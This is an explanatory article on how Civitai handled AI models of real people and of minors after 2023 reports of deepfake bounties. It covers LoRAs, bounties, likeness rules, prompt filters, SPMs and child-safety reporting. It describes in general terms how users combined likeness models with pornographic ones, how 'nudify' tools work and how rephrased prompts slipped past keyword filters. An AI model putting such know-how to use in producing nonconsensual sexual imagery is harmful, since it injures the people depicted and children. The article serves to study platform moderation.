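# Civitai's rules on real people and minors after the 2023 deepfake bounty reports

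## Civitai, its bounties and the reports of November 2023

Civitai is a website where people share AI models that generate images. Visitors can upload models, download other people's, or generate images on the site from a typed description. In October 2023 the company behind it, a start-up in Boise, Idaho, introduced bounties, which are public requests for a new model or image with a reward for the best entry. Four weeks later, the technology news site 404 Media published *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*, which found that many of the requests were for models of real people, nearly all of them women. Civitai spent much of the following year adding rules and filters on real people's likenesses, sexual content and minors.

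Civitai opened in November 2022, three months after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose files anyone could download and modify. Hobbyists began making variations of it, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) describes Civitai as the first and largest place to exchange them. Its chief executive, Justin Maier, called the site a "passion project" in an interview with the journalist Sharon Goldman, *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*. Sources differ on whether he founded it alone. TED Tech's *Building an AI creator community* names Maxfield Hulker as a second founder, and Civitai has called Maier co-founder in one press release and founder in another.

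By November 2023 the site had three million registered members, 10 million visitors a month and about 7,000 new members a day, according to the trade site Voicebot in *Stable Diffusion Synthetic Media Hub Civitai Raises $5.1M* (2023). Maier had started with four people and had 15 a year later. He told Goldman that users were generating three million images a day. Most of these never appeared in public. Wagner and Cetinic counted about 40 million images posted between late 2022 and the end of 2024, roughly two weeks' output at the rate Maier gave.

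Sources disagree about how much of the site was sexual. Maier put the share of posted content rated PG-13 or above at less than 20%. Wagner and Cetinic cite an earlier study that found 56% of images were rated above PG in October 2023, and their own count reached 80% by December 2024. Looser ratings in 2023 might explain part of that difference, but probably not most of it.

### What a LoRA does, and where the images are made

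A base model such as Stable Diffusion is a large file of numbers, which its developers set by training it on an enormous collection of captioned pictures. It can draw people in general, but it contains no information about most individuals' faces. Retraining the whole file to add one face would take a great deal of computing power. Making a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, takes less. The maker leaves the original numbers unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones on captioned pictures of the new subject.

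A LoRA saves space by storing its correction to the model as the product of two thin grids of numbers. A grid inside the model with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers, and a full correction to it would need another million. A LoRA can use two grids of, say, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, which together hold only 16,000. The file does nothing by itself, but when a user loads it alongside a base model, the resulting pictures show the new subject. Making and using a LoRA takes little skill, and Civitai members could upload example images to the site and have a working model after about an hour of processing.

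People make LoRAs of drawing styles, poses, clothes, cartoon characters and real people. Wagner and Cetinic found that 94% of the roughly 232,000 items on Civitai in January 2025 were LoRAs or similar add-ons, and that about 15% of these add-ons, some 33,000, reproduced the looks of a particular real person. Older deepfakes usually replaced part of an existing photograph, most often the face. With a LoRA the whole picture is new, so the person can appear in any setting the user can describe.

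Users can also load several add-ons at once. Before the bounties existed, 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* described how people combined a model of a specific woman with a separate model made for pornography. Civitai's rules forbade the resulting image, but the site hosted both files used to make it.

Civitai's control over such images depended on where users made them. Its on-site generator, which Civitai said it launched in September 2023, runs in a web browser. A user picks a base model, adds any LoRAs and types a prompt. In 2023 Civitai sent the prompt to a supplier, OctoML, which produced the image on Amazon's servers. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes this arrangement around the time OctoML broke with Civitai that December. Because every request passes through their systems, Civitai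 or its supplier can refuse or change the prompt, inspect the image or suspend the account.

Civitai has no such opening with a downloadable model, because the user runs it on a home computer with free software and neither the prompt nor the picture reaches the company. Civitai can remove the file from its site, which ends new downloads from that page, but existing copies still work. Rebecca Portnoff (2024) reviewed Civitai's child-safety measures for Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. In *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, she found that the company screened prompts for the models it ran in the cloud but had no equivalent for the ones it offered for download. Civitai kept offering models of real people until it banned them in May 2025, as 404 Media reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

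*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes a difficulty shared by all sites that host AI models. A photo-sharing service can look at a picture before deciding whether it may stay up, but a site that hosts models has to guess what pictures people will make with them. Some of those pictures will be harmless, and a harmful one may come from a model whose maker never intended it.

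### How a bounty works

Bounties are paid in Buzz, a virtual currency that Civitai introduced in October 2023 and sells at 1,000 per US dollar. Members can also earn Buzz. Civitai's *Buzz changes*, a post from 2024, describes a program that rewarded people for sharing models and know-how. Salad, a company that offered Buzz through its own online store, listed its uses as tipping creators, decorating a profile, training a LoRA on Civitai's servers and posting a bounty. The on-site image generator was free at first, but Civitai began charging Buzz for it in April 2024.

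An invented case shows how the parts work together. It follows the procedure in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026), which collected the bounties from roughly the first 14 months of the bounty feature.

A user wants pictures of an actress from a television series. He opens a bounty with her name in the title and picks "LoRA" from the seven kinds of output. In the description he asks for a good likeness, close up and at full length. He uploads four publicity photographs as examples, sets a deadline two weeks away and offers 5,000 Buzz, which cost him five dollars. The page may carry a likeness notice, which states the rules for real people and provides a way to request removal.

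Other members can now like the bounty, comment on it or follow it. Three of them each train a LoRA on photographs of the actress and submit it as an entry. The user compares the entries and chooses a winner, who receives the 5,000 Buzz to spend on the site. The bounty's status then changes from active to awarded. If nobody had won, it would have expired. The actress has had no part in this and may well not know that it happened.

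Unlike a single picture, a LoRA lets anyone who has the file make any number of images, even if they had nothing to do with the original request. Ghosh and colleagues point out that such files can circulate well after the bounty has closed. Even if the original request was mild, whoever holds the file can combine it with other models to make images that are not.

Most bounties also asked for LoRAs, which made up 2,936 of the 4,847 that Ghosh and colleagues gathered, against 1,450 requests for images. Of all bounties, 84% ended in an award. The researchers identified 323 requests for the likeness of a real person, of which 290 concerned women, 32 men and one a non-binary person. Actors and actresses were by far the largest group of targets, followed by influencers, adult performers, artists and models. The most active fifth of the members who posted such requests accounted for about 56% of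 them.

The 323 requests are just under 7% of the total, compared with the 10% Civitai reported in November 2023. The two figures are compatible because the company was describing the first few weeks, while the researchers could count only bounties that were still public when they collected their data, which excluded any that Civitai had already removed. Bounties are also no longer the only way to order a LoRA on the site. In its release notes, Civitai describes paid commissions, under which a member hires a particular creator and the company holds the Buzz in escrow until the buyer accepts the work.

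### The reports of November 2023

404 Media published its report on 13 November 2023, when the feature was about a month old. Many of the bounties it found were for recreating celebrities and social media influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for a private person with no significant online presence.

That single case matters more than its number suggests, because a famous actress has agents and lawyers who may come across such a page, whereas a private person would probably never look for one. It also fits a warning that Hany Farid, an expert in image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, had given in 404 Media's earlier investigation. He said the threat had moved from people with a large digital footprint to "anyone with even a modest digital footprint". He also said that money gave people a further reason to make and spread the images, and the bounties offered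 payment for that kind of work.

One of the women with a bounty on her likeness, an Instagram influencer, told 404 Media that she was very afraid of what this could become. She had dealt with misuse of her image for years, but this had never occurred to her, and she did not know what she could do about it. "The only thing I think about is how it could affect me mentally," she said.

Her fear applies even if no one has asked for a sexual image of her. Most bounties for real people did not openly ask for one. Ghosh and colleagues classed 299 of their 323 as work-safe, meaning that no example image was rated above PG-13 and the text did not ask for explicit content. But a work-safe bounty still results in a file that can be used to make sexual images on computers that Civitai does not control. Defenders of the feature could fairly say that a request for an ordinary likeness broke no rule.

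The day after the report, 14 November, Civitai announced that it had raised $5.1 million in a first funding round led by Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. 404 Media's own inquiry partly explains the timing, since the press release appeared minutes after its reporter asked a Civitai employee about the investment, according to *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn*. The deal seems to predate the controversy, since the firm's website already listed Civitai job openings that were more than 30 days old.

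Civitai responded to the criticism by saying that the problem was small. It pointed to the 10% figure and to its restrictions on generating images of real people on the site without permission. A few weeks later, Goldman asked Maier why he did not simply keep sexual material off the site. Maier said that he was no fan of pornography himself, having grown up Mormon, and then cited the parable of the weeds from the Gospel of Matthew, in which servants leave the weeds standing until harvest so as not to pull up the wheat. He also said that people who wanted explicit images had made the models better at depicting anatomy, which improved everybody else's pictures. This may well be true of anatomy in general, but it is much less clear how it applies to models of identifiable people, which train a generator to reproduce one person's face and add nothing that other users need.

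### Main policy events, November 2023 to December 2024

- 13 November 2023: 404 Media reports on bounties for real people.
- By early December 2023: Civitai opens a safety center on its website.
- 5 December 2023: Civitai blocks on-site prompts that pair certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, and adds an automatic safeguard against sexual images of minors.
- 9 December 2023: 404 Media reports that OctoML is ending its business with Civitai.
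- April 2024: Civitai announces its semi-permeable membrane (SPM), a small add-on that suppresses a chosen concept in an image model.
- 23 April 2024: Civitai adopts the child-safety principles of Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a second nonprofit.
- July 2024: Civitai submits its first progress report on those principles.
- October 2024: Civitai tells Thorn that it has made no further progress since July.

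## What the rules allowed for real people, and how a depicted person could object

From late 2023 through 2024, Civitai let its members make, share and request models of real people without those people's consent. Under the likeness notice, members could use these models only to make work-safe images for non-commercial purposes. Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people. These terms lasted until Civitai banned models of real people, a change 404 Media reported in May 2025.

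### The limits on pictures and on payment

The central sentence of Civitai's Real People Policy was "Portraying real people in any mature or suggestive context is strictly prohibited," as quoted in AIPressRoom's *Civitai founder champions open source, downplays AI deepfake porn*, a repost of the article based on the December 2023 interview with Maier. About a year later, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost the same sentence on the site, along with examples of clothing, poses and body parts that Civitai would not accept. The core of the ban seems to have stayed the same during that time.

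"Suggestive" is a broad word, and it doesn't match the site's ratings well. Civitai's PG-13 category, which counts as work-safe, includes revealing clothing and "sexy attire". A picture of a real actress in a bikini could therefore be rated work-safe and still break the policy if a moderator found it suggestive.

The scope of the non-commercial condition is less clear. Members paid for bounties in Buzz, and Hawkins and colleagues found that real-person models had collected almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips, worth roughly $1,500. Since members could pay for models of real people, the condition probably applied to how the pictures were used afterwards, such as putting an actress's face in an advertisement. That protects a celebrity's endorsement income but does little for a private person, who has none.

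Civitai also wrote that "everyone has the right to their own likeness" and that it did not condone depicting people in ways they had not explicitly agreed to. Hawkins and colleagues point out that, despite this principle, Civitai never banned models made without consent. A model with mild sample images broke no rule, even if its tags or description hinted at sexual use. Hugging Face, a larger site for AI models of all kinds, prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people shown, but the researchers still found almost 200 models of real people there. They found far more on Civitai, but the two sites attract different users, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to Hugging Face's stricter rule.

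Civitai applied its policy to bounties mainly when someone published the resulting model. According to AIPressRoom, the company said that only the person who had posted a bounty could see the entries. To publish a model they had received, that person had to add at least three sample images, which went through the same filters as any other upload. When the software detected both a real-person model and suggestive content, a human moderator reviewed the image before it appeared.

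At least one member thought this worked poorly. In *Facial Recognition*, a request on Civitai's feedback board, a user called MajMorse wrote that people often posted explicit images of real people in breach of the rules. MajMorse said moderators would catch a famous face but might dismiss a report about somebody less well known, especially someone from outside the English-speaking world. This is one person's impression, with no figures to support it. It is plausible, though, because moderators can apply a rule about real people only if they realise that the person shown is real.

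### Which rules came before the bounty reports

Maier said the policies predated 404 Media's coverage and that the new safety center only made them easier to find. He had an interest in saying so, and Goldman wrote that a public relations firm had offered her the interview so that Civitai could give its side.

However, 404 Media, a critic of the company, supports him on the ban on sexual depictions. In its investigation from before the bounties, it already called combining real-person and pornographic models "technically not allowed", and its reporters had no reason to credit the company with a rule it lacked. Gorwa and Veale cite a Civitai page called "Rules: Real People", but this is weaker evidence. Their journal received the article on 27 November 2023, two weeks after the bounty report, and they could have added the citation at any time before the journal accepted it in January.

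There is no comparable evidence that the non-commercial condition or the likeness notice existed before November 2023, and no dated policy text shows whether they did. Civitai publishes its website's code in a repository that dates to October 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The repository's change history might show when programmers added the notice. That date would only be the latest the rule could have begun, because a company can enforce a rule for months before adding a notice about it.

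### Tools advertised for undressing people

By July 2024 Civitai had added a rule about "nudifying" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It told Thorn that it no longer allowed any model or workflow advertised as nudifying "real images" of "real people", and that its existing ban on sexual depictions and its technical filters already caught a significant part of this activity. Portnoff published these statements in September 2024 without auditing them.

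Portnoff objected that the rule depended on how a maker advertised a tool. The underlying technology works on photographs of children as well as adults, whatever the maker writes on the page, and people had already used it on children. She wanted Civitai either to ban all nudifying tools or to find another way to keep people from using them on pictures of children.

The narrower rule has some merit, because some add-ons that change how a model draws bodies have uses with invented characters, and moderators can check a description much faster than they can test what a file can do. But moderators can learn very little from a description about how people will use an add-on, since users choose the photographs.

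When Portnoff asked how many nudifying tools Civitai had removed, the company said it would have the figure in time for the next report. Later evidence suggests that the rule left some prominent files in place. On 19 January 2025, Wagner and Cetinic found an add-on with "Nudify" in its name among the 30 most downloaded on the site. The ranking counts downloads over a file's lifetime, so it doesn't measure how many people downloaded the add-on after the rule took effect. The file was still available six months later. Its title mentioned neither real images nor real people, so it may well have complied with the rule.

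### Asking Civitai to remove a likeness

A depicted person who wanted a bounty taken down first had to find it. Nobody has reported that Civitai contacted people when a member asked for a model of them. If the bounty page carried the likeness notice, they could read that the bounty concerned a real person's likeness and that Civitai permitted only work-safe, non-commercial use, and they could follow the notice to request removal.

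Hawkins and colleagues describe the removal request as a route for individuals who want their own likeness removed. Other visitors could use the ordinary reporting system to report violations. According to Portnoff, someone who reported a model had to complete a long form and supply evidence of a violation, including evidence that the model had produced the offending image. This would be hard to prove about a picture found elsewhere on the internet. A removal request seems not to have required any violation, which made it much more useful than a report against a work-safe model.

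The notice appeared on the pages of individual bounties, and Civitai has not explained whether a successful request also covered other bounties and models of the same person, or whether it stopped members from posting new ones. Because entries were private, the depicted person also could not see what other members had submitted.

It is also unknown what proof, if any, Civitai required, how quickly it responded, and how many requests it received. Asking for identity documents would have meant that a person had to send more personal data to the site hosting a bounty on her. If Civitai asked for no proof, anyone could have had pages removed by pretending to be the person in them. Maier said only that people rarely reached out. He gave a rough figure only for a separate procedure for artists who believed that a model had been trained on their pictures, under which Civitai asks the model's maker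 to take it down. He said the company had gone through it "maybe five or six times".

In the best documented removal, Civitai took down the bounty on the Instagram influencer who had spoken to 404 Media. Maier said the company had never heard from her but acted because it had seen her concern. He also said Civitai tried to make it "as obvious as possible" that people could ask for removal. But the influencer, who knew about the bounty, had not known what she could do about it.

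### The burden of an opt-out

A small number of removal requests is poor evidence that few people objected, because only someone who knows about a page can complain about it, and many had little chance of knowing. Hawkins and colleagues found a model of a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Wagner and Cetinic found that many makers of real-person models disguised the name to avoid detection, which would also hide the model from a woman who searched the site for her own name. One search is also not enough, because a requester can post a new bounty at any time for a few dollars.

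The case for an opt-out is mostly practical. Civitai had a small staff, and Maier said members were adding 500 models a day. Checking consent for every model of a real person would have been slow, and most celebrities would never have answered a fan who wanted an ordinary portrait. This argument is fairly strong for models in general but weaker for bounties. Ghosh and colleagues found 323 requests for real people over about 68 weeks, or just under five a week. The true number was higher, because Civitai had removed some before the researchers counted them, but a small team still seems capable of having checked them all.

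Maier said that Civitai was working on a different solution, a way for people to "claim their likeness" and so own the AI-generated version of themselves, but he gave no details. *Facial Recognition* proposed a version of this idea in which people, or their representatives, should be able to verify their identity and refuse any use of their likeness on the site. Civitai would then treat every later image of them as a violation.

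With a standing refusal of this kind, people would not have to file a request for each page. They would still need to have heard of Civitai, and the company would need photographs of them to compare with new uploads. The feedback board lists the proposal as awaiting review by developers. Hawkins and colleagues described the site's rules about a year after Maier's interview, and they mentioned the option to request removal but no way to claim a likeness.

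### How consistently the notice appeared

The only systematic test of the likeness notice is by Ghosh and colleagues, published in January 2026. They saved every public bounty page twice, once with Civitai's blurring of mature content on and once with it off. Pages displayed explicit example images only when blurring was off, but displayed the images' ratings when it was on. The study covers the 4,847 bounties captured both times, which were posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025.

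The researchers gave each bounty the rating of its most explicit example image and counted bounties rated R or above as explicit. These made up 43% of the total, and 17% of all bounties had at least one image rated XXX. The explicit share grew over time, and by September 2024 it was more than half of each week's new bounties. As a check, the researchers ran the images through OpenAI's moderation software. The two sets of ratings matched for 77% of bounties, and for 84% if R-rated bounties were counted as safe for work, so Civitai's ratings were somewhat stricter.

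To find requests for real people, they then gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, the title, description and pictures from each of the 2,752 bounties with work-safe images. They told it to look for such requests before considering any other theme. They had chosen this model after comparing it with another on 150 hand-labelled bounties. It identified 315 requests, and a human reviewer rejected 16, leaving 299.

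To identify the explicit group, the researchers gave the language model only titles and descriptions, because it would not process the most graphic pictures. It flagged 31 requests, and the reviewer rejected seven, leaving 24. Finally, the researchers recorded whether each of the 323 pages carried the notice. The counts in this table of pages with and without the notice are calculated from the percentages that Ghosh and colleagues give.

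| | Work-safe requests | Explicit requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total for real people | 299 | 24 |
| Of women | 267 | 23 |
| Of men | 31 | 1 |
| Of a non-binary person | 1 | 0 |
| With the likeness notice | 85.6% (about 256) | 58.3% (14) |
| Without it | about 43 | 10 |

Ghosh and colleagues stress that the notice appeared on 85.6% of work-safe requests but 58.3% of explicit ones, and they describe it as missing from almost half of the explicit requests. It was missing from ten of 24 pages. With so few cases, a single bounty moves the percentage by about four points, and a standard calculation for a sample of this size gives a range of roughly 39% to 76% for the explicit requests. Even the top of that range is below 85.6%, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the exact size of the gap deserves little weight, and a depicted person was more likely to come across an unmarked page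 in the work-safe group, which had 43 of them.

The 14 explicit requests that carried the notice may be the more troubling ones. Civitai had marked each page as concerning a real person and had rated at least one of its example images R or higher, yet the page was still up. Automatic systems could have applied both labels without any moderator noticing the combination. An R rating can also indicate graphic violence, so a few of the 24 requests may not have been sexual.

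The method could also have made the figure for explicit requests too high, because screening by text alone would miss a request that identified its target only in the pictures. About 11% of bounties with work-safe images asked for a real person, compared with about 1% of those with explicit images. Some of that difference probably comes from requests that the screening missed, though members may also have been obeying the rule, or Civitai may have deleted the worst requests before the researchers collected the pages. If Civitai also relied on a bounty's wording to decide where the notice belonged, the missed requests would lack it more often, and the true figure would be lower than 58.3%.

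The study's split between work-safe and other requests seems to be based only on the example images, so some of the 299 work-safe requests may have asked in words for more explicit content than their images showed. A request with PG-13 images might also have counted as work-safe in the study but been too suggestive for the Real People Policy.

Civitai may have changed the notice over time or added it to some pages late. The researchers saw each page only as it stood when they collected it, which for the earliest bounties was more than a year after posting. They also counted what people requested, not what they received. A member could answer a mild request with an explicit entry, and neither the researchers nor the person depicted would have seen it.

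Four of the requesters said they had a right to the likeness. Three said they wanted models of themselves; two of these requests were for work-safe pictures, and one was apparently open to explicit ones. The fourth requester said the example pictures were of his wife, but only after other members had publicly questioned the ethics of his bounty. Any of these claims may be true; Maier himself had made a model of each member of his family before he started Civitai. Ghosh and colleagues point out that such claims are difficult to verify, and that even when one is true, the person in the pictures has no way to confirm that she has agreed.

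## Filters on the image generator and the protection of minors

In the first week of December 2023, the public learned that people at Civitai's supplier had doubts about what users were making with the on-site generator. Both companies changed their filters within days.

### The week OctoML left

On 5 December, 404 Media published an investigation based on leaked messages and documents from OctoML, the company that turned Civitai users' prompts into images. OctoML executives had said that some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". According to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* (2023), messages on OctoML's internal chat identified the third most downloaded model on Civitai as a source of such content, even though it was labelled fairly safe for work. If the messages were right, the problem was not limited to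 obscure, specialised files, and banning those files would not have solved it.

Civitai introduced two measures the same day. One was a filter that blocked prompts combining the names of certain celebrities with sexual terms. When 404 Media tested the filter two days later, it worked for two world-famous singers, but the generator still made sexual images of other celebrities. The reporters did not say how many names they tried, so the test doesn't give a failure rate. The results suggest that the filter relied on a list of names, which is unlikely to have included private people.

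The other measure was an embedding, a short learned sequence of numbers that an image generator processes like an extra word in the prompt. Civitai applied it automatically whenever it detected a mature theme or keyword. On the embedding's page, the company said the embedding pushed the model away from depicting children as far as the technology allowed. This was weaker than a block because the generator still produced a picture.

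Civitai seems to have switched the embedding on shortly before the article appeared, since one user wrote on 5 December that they had noticed it the previous night and thought it "a little shady". By that evening in London, the embedding's page showed that Civitai had applied it to more than 1.4 million images. If Civitai generated three million images a day, as Maier claimed, nearly half of all requests may have triggered it. Some of those prompts were probably harmless but happened to contain a listed word.

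Later that week OctoML added a filter of its own, which blocked even ordinary requests for adult nudity. A Civitai community manager told users that the filter would probably block "perfectly safe images" and sent them to OctoML's contact form. OctoML at first indicated that it would keep working with Civitai, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. By Saturday 9 December it had decided to end the relationship.

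OctoML's filter, the strictest of the week, lasted only a few days because OctoML could not stop Civitai from taking the work to another supplier. Civitai told its users that it wanted one "who believes in the open source way". By Saturday morning it had found a candidate and said explicit images could return the next day.

On 20 December, Fortune (2023) reported that David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, had named Civitai as a site without adequate safeguards against images of children. Thiel was arguing that websites should stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download. His criticism need not mean that he had overlooked the new embedding, because neither of Civitai's measures affected downloaded files.

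### The rules on minors and the commitments of April 2024

Civitai's terms of service prohibited using models from the site to make AI-generated CSAM or other sexually exploitative depictions of children. They also prohibited all photorealistic depictions of children, even innocent ones. One reason for such a broad rule is that a model trained on adult sexual images and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two, even if its training data contained no CSAM. The rule also spares moderators from deciding whether a realistic picture of a child is sexual.

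*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) reports that Civitai found it hard to write consistent guidelines for anime-style depictions of children and passed borderline cases to its senior moderators.

A user whose prompt the filters caught received a warning, and repeated attempts led to suspension. Civitai said that when moderators confirmed a user had made or uploaded illegal material, it removed the material, banned the account and reported the case to NCMEC.

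On 23 April 2024 Civitai joined nine other companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, in adopting the Safety by Design principles of Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The principles consist of nine commitments, three each on developing, releasing and maintaining AI models. The commitments most relevant to Civitai are to keep abusive content out of its services, to minimise its hosting of models that can generate CSAM, and to remove models built for that purpose. Civitai said that many of the principles were "already in place".

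Civitai also agreed to report on its progress every three months, whereas most of the larger companies chose to report once a year. Thorn collected the information through a survey and sometimes a follow-up interview, and did not audit the answers. After the first round, in July 2024, Portnoff judged that two of the nine commitments did not apply to Civitai because it developed no models. She found that Civitai had no gaps in one of the other seven, had made some progress on four, and had not started on two.

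### From a prompt to a report

Civitai screened prompts typed into its on-site generator for requests for sexual images of minors. It first compared the text with a large set of patterns, which covered 18,000 concepts and permutations by the start of 2025, according to *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), the company's own account of its moderation. Civitai also sent prompts to a moderation service run by OpenAI. Civitai's detection software also considered the user's earlier prompts, since a request that looks innocent alone may look less so alongside them.

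If the software flagged a prompt as an attempt to make AI-generated CSAM, the user immediately saw a warning. Civitai told Thorn that a moderator then reviewed every flagged prompt and any image made from it. If the moderator confirmed that an image was AI-generated CSAM, the company reported it to NCMEC and named the model used, if it knew which one.

Each update to the pattern matching took days. Whenever people found a new way to phrase a forbidden request, a developer had to write a patch and a colleague had to review it. Civitai later compared the work to whack-a-mole.

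Users could report images, models, comments and accounts. When Civitai removed a model after a report, it stored the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, and blocked later uploads with the same hash. This kept out copies of the same file, but not new models trained for the same purpose. Civitai also kept a list of hashes for the images it had removed.

Civitai also ran image-recognition software, partly its own and partly Amazon's, on pictures users uploaded. The software was used to detect minors and sexual content, and to compare faces with an unspecified database of "known individuals" to catch sexual deepfakes.

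This scanning applied to uploads, according to the corrected version of Portnoff's report. She had first described it as part of the generator, but corrected this after Civitai explained that its generator did not accept images as input. The second report repeats the uncorrected passage, which could mislead readers into thinking that the generator scanned images in 2024.

Civitai said its in-house image detectors were 75% to 80% accurate but did not explain how it had measured this. A single percentage also doesn't show how many of the errors are missed violations and how many are false alarms. If, for example, 100 out of 100,000 uploads broke the rules and a detector was right 80% of the time about both good and bad images, it would catch 80 violations and miss 20. It would also flag 19,980 harmless images, which moderators would have to separate from the 80 violations.

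### How an SPM works

A prompt filter can only stop requests it recognises. An SPM works inside the image model and makes it worse at drawing a forbidden subject, even when the prompt gets past the filter. Civitai announced the technology in April 2024 as a way to "disable an AI model's ability to generate harmful content". The method comes from *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, a 2023 paper by Mengyao Lyu and colleagues, whose code Civitai adapted and published.

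An SPM is much like a very thin LoRA. Instead of two thin grids it stores a single row and a single column, so correcting a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 takes just 2,000 numbers. If *x* is the signal that enters a layer of the model and *W* is the layer's original grid, the layer would normally pass on *Wx*. With the SPM attached it passes on

*Wx* + (*a* · *x*) *b*

where *a* and *b* are the learned row and column. The product *a* · *x* is a single number that measures how strongly the signal resembles the unwanted concept, and *b* is the correction to apply. If the prompt has nothing to do with the concept, *a* · *x* is close to zero and the signal passes through almost unchanged. This is where the name "semi-permeable" comes from.

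Image generators of this type start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt. To make an SPM against cats, a developer gives the model the word "cat" and adjusts *a* and *b* until the model removes noise as it would for a substitute, such as an empty prompt. The training also penalises any change in the model's response to other concepts, so that it can still generate dogs normally.

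A developer needs no pictures to train an SPM, which is a large advantage when the target is CSAM, because possessing examples is a crime. Each file is tiny, at 1.7 megabytes for an early version of Stable Diffusion, and an SPM trained on one model works on closely related models without further training. Civitai hosted many variations on a few base models, so the method suited the site well.

Civitai trained separate SPMs for different concepts and merged them into one, the way people merge LoRAs. In the original method, the software adjusts each SPM's strength according to how closely the prompt matches its concept. Lyu and colleagues warn that this adjustment does not operate when someone loads an SPM like an ordinary LoRA, and that images of unrelated subjects are then degraded more. Civitai's merge seems to leave no way to adjust each SPM separately, so it probably had the same effect.

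CSAM is also harder to suppress than most of the concepts for which the researchers released SPMs, which included cartoon characters, painters' styles and nudity. Civitai allowed adult nudity and innocent pictures of children that weren't photorealistic, so it had to block sexual images of children without blocking either of these. Its published code comes with advice to test the merged SPM but no results from Civitai's own tests, so nobody outside the company can say how often it failed.

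### The figures Civitai supplied

Civitai told Thorn that it had sent NCMEC 72 reports in the first half of 2024. It could not say how many concerned uploads and how many concerned the generator, or supply most of the other numbers Thorn had requested. Later reports included more figures. The figures in this table all come from Civitai and are running totals from April 2024, unless marked as monthly rates.

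| | By October 2024 | By January 2025 | By April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts detected as violations | over 120,000 | 252,511 | 338,292 |
| User reports about models | over 2,000 | 11,048 | 13,156 |
| AI-generated CSAM found on the site | over 100 | 178 | 242 |
| Other CSAM found on the site | 2 | 61 | 91 |
| Models removed because they could produce AI-generated CSAM or similar material | 5 to 10 a month | 198 | 282 |
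| Blocked uploads of models made to produce AI-generated CSAM | over 400 | not given | 380 |
| Accounts banned | not given | 17,436 | 21,842 |

Some of these numbers are fairly consistent with earlier ones. Civitai said the 252,511 prompts made up 0.027% of all requests, which implies about 935 million requests in a little over nine months, or 3.3 million a day. That is close to the daily output Maier claimed in 2023.

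Other figures are inconsistent. A running total of blocked uploads cannot fall from over 400 to 380, so Civitai must have changed how it counted or got one of the figures wrong. Between the two counts, it told Portnoff that it was updating its tracking. Five to ten removals a month would have totalled at most about 60 models by October, but the total was 198 three months later. Either removals accelerated sharply or the earlier estimate was too low.

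Of the 120,000 prompts that Civitai had detected by October 2024, it said 100,000 could have led to AI-generated CSAM, but it had confirmed only a little over 100 cases of such material. The difference could mean that the filters stopped nearly every attempt before an image was generated. It could also mean that Civitai missed images, because it was not systematically checking the generator's output at the time and would not have found most images from prompts that the filters failed to recognise.

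### The gaps Thorn found, and what Civitai did about them

The lack of any systematic check on generated images was among the main gaps identified in Portnoff's first report. Civitai also did not test models before members uploaded them, compare images with the lists of known CSAM that companies share, or build SPMs or similar protections into the models it offered for download.

When Thorn asked again in the autumn of 2024, Civitai reported no further progress and told Portnoff that other work had taken priority. In the same survey, it said that moderation tools had taken up about a quarter of its development time and nearly 20% of its payroll costs. Both statements could be true, since keeping existing filters up to date takes a lot of work, but none of those gaps had closed six months after Civitai signed the commitments.

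The third report, covering November 2024 to January 2025, showed more progress. Civitai said it now scanned every image from its generator for minors and sexual content, again with detectors that were 75% to 80% accurate. It had started searching its whole collection daily for copies of models it had removed. It had also extended its ban on undressing tools to cover all of them, regardless of how they were advertised. That makes it harder to explain why the popular "Nudify" add-on was still available that summer.

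It is unclear when Civitai began scanning generated images. Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* dates the scanning to March 2025 and mentions none in its description of the system at the start of that year. The March change may have been a better detector added to an older one. Alternatively, since Thorn's third report seems not to have come out before March, Civitai may have described to Thorn a system it was only then installing. Either way, the generator ran without image scanning through most or all of 2024.

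Civitai made little headway on testing models before they went online. Its idea was to run each new model on isolated computers with a fixed set of prompts and have software inspect the results. In July 2024 it lacked the hardware to do this for every upload but hoped to have a trial version "later this year". It repeated that forecast to Thorn in the third report and in the annual report covering the period to April 2025.

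The shared lists contain hashes of CSAM that NCMEC has already verified, so a website can recognise a known photograph without anyone looking at it again. Civitai was trying to license Microsoft's matching software in July 2024 and was still trying in April 2025. By November 2025 it listed a partnership with Thorn to detect CSAM in uploaded and generated images.

The risk from pictures that members uploaded to train LoRAs on Civitai's servers received little attention in the first three reports. Civitai had told Thorn that it had no training data to clean because it did not develop models. Thorn accepted this, and its original assessment treated the commitment on training data as not applicable. In the annual report, Portnoff and Simpson record that Civitai now checked all of these picture sets with software and human review, and that it had found 74 instances of CSAM in them and reported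 them to NCMEC. It is unclear whether the 91 instances found on the site by then include these 74, but either way the picture sets were a substantial source of CSAM on Civitai.

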